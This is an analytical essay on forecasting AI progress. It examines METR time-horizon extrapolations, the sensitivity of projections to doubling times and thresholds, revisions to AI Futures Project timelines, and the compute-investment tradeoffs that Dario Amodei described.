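If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of *k*, the projected date moves by d × log₂ k months, where d is the doubling time in months. Even a tenfold error moves the date by only 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower. A twofold error, which is more typical of METR's estimates, moves it by 3.6 months at the faster pace and 7 at the slower.

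An error in the doubling time matters more as the threshold gets further away. Using a doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 delays the projected date for month-long tasks by 13 months and for year-long tasks (2,000 hours) by 25 months. The choice of threshold makes as much difference, as the table shows.

| Projection from Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
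| Working month at 50% success | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| The same, if the true starting horizon was 6 hours | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| Working month at 80% success | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| Working year at 50% success | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| Working year at 80% success | April 2029 | May 2032 |

Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes, so requiring 80% reliability delays the projected date by about as much as a tenfold error in the starting level would shift it. Two people who agree on every measurement can still give dates five years apart.

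The pace may also change on the way, but for a threshold as close as month-long tasks, the shape of the curve matters less than the current doubling time. One of the three lines in *METR Time Horizons* doubles quickly until the end of 2026 and then returns to the 7-month pace. With 3.6-month doublings until then, AI reaches month-long tasks in June 2027. That is less than three months later than on the fast path, because three of the 3.8 doublings needed happen by the end of 2026. Year-long tasks are delayed more, arriving 15 months later than on the fast path. If every doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach month-long tasks only about two months sooner.

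A forecaster can check the projection by restarting it from newer data. Faisal reports a working week for GPT-6 Astra. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours on 20 November, the date of METR's update, it falls between the slow path's 31 hours and the fast path's 75. Two more doublings would then reach month-long tasks, in July 2027 at the fast rate or February 2028 at the slow one. Those dates are 7 months apart, compared with 13 in the earlier projection.

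Growth from 12 hours to 40 in nine and a half months is a doubling every 5.5 months, slower than METR's figure of 3.6 months. That could mean a slowdown, but METR changed its tasks in between, and the 12-hour estimate may have been too high. If we start instead from the 7 hours 11 minutes that METR got for Opus 4.6 on private tasks alone, the doubling time is 3.8 months. When the period is short, an error in the starting or ending estimate looks like a change of pace.

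### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40. Cotra started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and applied the long-run pace of slightly less than two doublings a year. This gave somewhat less than 20 hours, which Cotra raised to 24 because growth might have sped up.

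Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Reaching 100 hours from 12 takes about three doublings in eleven months, so the new guess in effect shortened the doubling time from nearly 6 months to about 3.5.

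November's 40 hours is at the top of the range Cotra gave in January, but less than half of the March figure. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of December. The January forecast would then be too low, and the March correction too high, by about the same number of doublings. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks have changed and the 40 hours comes from a press report about public models.

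Cotra had already doubted that METR could build enough tasks to measure the horizon through the end of the year. A more basic worry is that a model may not need to master tasks longer than 80 hours if, as Cotra suspects, most month-long projects are bundles of shorter tasks.

The projection would then have the wrong threshold. Eighty hours is only 2.7 doublings from 12 hours, and the doublings after that would change little. How precisely a task is specified matters as much. Cotra noted that on some extremely well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, agents seemed to have horizons of more than a hundred hours in early 2026, when METR's estimate for its own tasks was 12 hours. For work that can be specified that precisely, the fast path was already about three doublings further along.

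### Schrittwieser's three predictions

Schrittwieser's 2025 essay contains three dated predictions, so it is easier to judge than most arguments of its kind. He expected models to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026, at least one model to match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and models to outperform experts frequently on many tasks by the end of 2027.

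Opus 4.6 met Schrittwieser's first prediction almost five months early, if an eight-hour day means an eight-hour task at 50% success. At 80% success, it fell far short, as did Todd's 6-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. The more lenient 50% threshold is the fair test because Schrittwieser was extrapolating METR's 50% horizons, but an employer would hardly call a worker autonomous if they failed half their assignments.

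For the second, he had relied on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives GPT-5.4's score as about 83%. By that measure, the prediction came true well before its deadline.

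The second prediction looks much less secure in one real workplace. Hong found in November that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of the organisation's own tasks. GDPval tasks require a finished product from a clear brief, so a model can win those comparisons and still fail at a job that depends on a colleague's taste or on noticing that an experiment went wrong. The prediction is therefore right about the benchmark but doubtful as a claim about expert work. The third prediction isn't due for another year.

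### Where forecasts ran too fast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also put numbers and dates in its scenario, and some of its earliest predictions were too high. In April 2025, it predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the score reached 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of the predicted June. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

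Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the numerical predictions into a single estimate of pace, roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. At a fraction *p* of that speed, an event the scenario places *m* months after publication happens after m/p months. The scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and lasts a year, so at 65% it would run from December 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, the estimate they adopted in July after more data came in, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028.

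The forecast's accuracy depends heavily on which version of it is tested. METR's 80% horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the forecast's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer measure of the forecast as presented to the public, though 1.04 is a better guide to the quality of the model.

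The estimated pace rose again in August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%. The update left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly missed SWE-bench target. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating the current speed, but it also raises the average, so the increase from 65% doesn't by itself show that AI progress had sped up.

A survey of 421 forecasters gives a broader picture of one-year predictions. They were mostly early-career people who expected very capable AI soon, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

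| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

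Even these enthusiasts substantially underestimated three of the seven results. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the results about as well as those who expected them later, so forecasting a year of benchmarks accurately is little evidence that someone's longer-term dates are right.

The median revenue forecast was too low because both its starting figure and its growth rate were too low. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but its OpenAI component was four months old, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, while revenue actually grew 4.8-fold in 2025. The outdated start lowered the forecast by a factor of about 1.36 and the growth rate lowered it by a factor of 1.4, so the two errors contributed almost equally. Over three years, the same error in annual growth would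 have compounded, while the error from the starting figure would have stayed the same.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published AI 2027, has repeatedly revised its forecasts and explained why. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Here AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and those for April follow from a later update.

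| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | First models, with Lifland allowing for their flaws |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, signs that AI slowed programmers, a slower 2025 than the boldest forecasts |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events behind the scenario, early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
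| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |

Newspapers that reported the January figures as a retreat from a prediction of AGI in 2027 were comparing the authors' old most likely year with their new medians. The medians had been later than 2027 from the start. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median well after its most likely year, so this comparison shows a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. The authors did also move their forecasts later over nine months, Kokotajlo by about two and a half years and Lifland by about three and a half.

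In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its date for a superhuman coder by five years under Lifland's settings, mostly because it rethought its model. About two of those years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could automate all coding. One came from slower growth in computing power and staff, one from recognising that researchers also need computing power for experiments, and one from revised estimates, including that of horizon growth. Slower growth in METR's 80% horizons accounted for only 0.6 of a year.

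In the spring, new measurements mattered more. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

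In the basic projection, the shorter doubling time saves about 18 months and the lower threshold about 6. Starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, reaching a three-year task takes 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old doubling time. At the new doubling time of 4 months, it takes 49 months, and lowering the threshold to a one-year task reduces this to 43. The AI Futures Project's own dates are earlier and moved by less, because its model also includes a faster-than-exponential curve and limits on computing power.

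By August the forecasters had lost confidence in thresholds of this kind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls it a huge weakness that nobody knows which horizon would be enough for an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be. Its preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simple version of the model, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

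A 20-fold uplift has a clearer meaning than a one-year horizon, but the starting level of uplift is much harder to measure. The next table changes only the starting level and keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers.

| Present coding uplift | Where it comes from | Months to 20-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 |

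When a value rises from 1.04 to 4, the part above 1 grows 75-fold, which is more than six doublings. Errors in the starting level usually matter little, but they matter here because the trend starts so close to 1.

Kokotajlo was encouraged that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same person had guessed the inputs to all three. The update acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers.

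The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would make human researchers unnecessary at an AI company. They put the chance of AGI, as defined in the table, before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

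The forecasters checked the conclusion with several simpler extrapolations. Continuing the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research gave July or September 2027, and continuing the reported gains in staff productivity gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their model that matched the new speed-up, the median was February 2027. Also requiring the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May moved the median later. They published quickly and said the modelling might contain mistakes, though they doubted that any would change the broad conclusion.

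### What the revisions reveal about the method

Forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something, and the direction of the next change should be unpredictable. By that standard, forecast dates that moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026 are a better sign than dates that drift steadily in one direction. Headlines quoted only the medians, but the ranges were very wide. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% range for full automation of coding ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so a two-year shift in the median was small compared with the uncertainty.

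The reasons for the changes are more worrying, because the forecast moved by years on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, which hardly anyone had measured. The biggest single cause of the delay in December 2025 was the assumption that AI would speed up research less in the years before full automation. Eleven months later, the biggest cause of the move to earlier dates was an estimate that AI was speeding up research far more than the model allowed. The METR estimate behind the second change is uncertain. If Anthropic's progress had sped up only 1.3-fold, the bottom of the range METR would find unsurprising, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold, and the case for revising the forecast would be far weaker.

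The AI Futures Project has a reasonable defence, which is that Kokotajlo said in advance what would change his mind. His December 2025 list included continued fast growth in time horizons, and that growth led to the spring revision. Most people who talk about AI timelines never commit to such a test. The record supports using these models to find out which assumptions matter, but not treating the latest median as a date to plan around.

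Projecting time horizons is more reliable because extending METR's curve by two or three doublings requires no theory of research automation. The large changes in the forecasts came from later steps, where forecasters had to decide what time horizon amounts to an automated coder and how quickly such a coder would improve AI.

### What it costs to be a year early

Companies have to buy computing power before they know how fast the technology and its revenue will grow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this problem in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Fortune (2026) reported in February. Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Data centres take a year or two to build and reserve, so the company had to decide then how much capacity to have at the end of 2027.

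| Assumption about growth | Yearly revenue at the end of 2026 | At the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion |

If revenue grows tenfold a year, a company whose forecast is one year early will have a tenth of the revenue it expected. Amodei said that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion of computing power a year, even $800 billion of revenue would leave it bankrupt. Anthropic therefore bought less computing power than its fastest projection called for and accepted that it might be unable to serve every customer.

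Patel found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's confidence that AI would match a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. He thought a company that expected this should buy as much as it could. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon trillions in revenue would follow. It might take one year, two, or possibly five. A forecast of capability gives a date for the technology but not for the revenue, and whether a company can pay its bills depends on when the revenue arrives.

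Amodei's rough figures also show why a company might expect fast growth and still not buy enough computing power to serve it. In his example, $50 billion of computing power for customers supports $150 billion of revenue. An extra dollar of capacity therefore earns a $2 profit if customers want it and loses $1 if they don't. A buyer who cared only about average profit would buy it whenever the chance of that demand was above one in three. A company that could go bankrupt should require better odds, because after bankruptcy it couldn't earn back its losses in later years.

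Patel's best reply was that a rival might buy the trillion dollars' worth of computing power and pull ahead, particularly if the AI could do research for its owner without needing customers. Amodei granted that the extra power would help somewhat, but said the returns diminish and the rival might go bankrupt first. His argument is strong for a single company that has to pay its bills, but it applies less to the whole industry, which he expected to be spending several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029.

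Governments face a different tradeoff. A safety rule that takes 18 months to pass and enforce would have to start in October 2026 to be ready for month-long tasks in April 2028. If those tasks arrive in March 2027, the rule should have started in September 2025, before anyone had measured Opus 4.6. Governments that wait until the date is certain will therefore be late if progress is fast.

Lifland and colleagues conclude from their November forecast that an industry-wide pause or slowdown is urgent, because companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. But earlier revisions moved the forecast date by years within months, so a critic could object that a halt based on it might give up useful technology without good reason. The objection is weaker against preparations that would do little harm if the date is wrong, such as drafting the rule now and bringing it into force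 only when models pass an agreed test. This approach also avoids choosing a doubling time, but it needs a test that isn't already too easy for the newest models.

### What a forecaster should declare

A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* used a doubling time of 125 days to project a one-month horizon at 80% reliability for February 2029. Starting from Opus 4.6's measured 80% horizon, the same doubling time gives July 2028 for a 167-hour month. Seven months at that rate is about a threefold increase in the horizon, so the gap could come from starting on a fitted trend line below Opus 4.6 or from counting more hours in a month. Neither date is wrong, but readers need the starting level and the number of hours to compare them.

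For a projection of time horizons, readers need to know:

- the set of tasks, the success rate and the threshold in hours, with the reason that threshold matters
- the starting model, its measured horizon and the date
- the doubling time, the period it comes from and any change the forecaster expects
- whether the forecast covers public models only or also unreleased ones
- whether the date is a median or a most likely year, and how wide the range is
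- whether the forecast assumes that governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether it was predicting what would happen or what would be technically possible. It then stated the distinction explicitly in its forecasts. This change makes its earlier and later dates harder to compare.

One might forecast that the best public model will reach a 50% horizon of 167 hours on METR's TH2 tasks between July 2027 and February 2028, starting from 40 hours in November 2026. This assumes that the doubling time stays between 3.6 and 7 months and that nobody deliberately slows development. By the end of May 2027, the horizon would be about 130 hours at the faster pace and about 75 at the slower one, so anyone could begin to tell which pace is more accurate before July. For work as messy as OpenAI's internal tasks, Naam's 33-fold gap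 would add 18 to 35 months.
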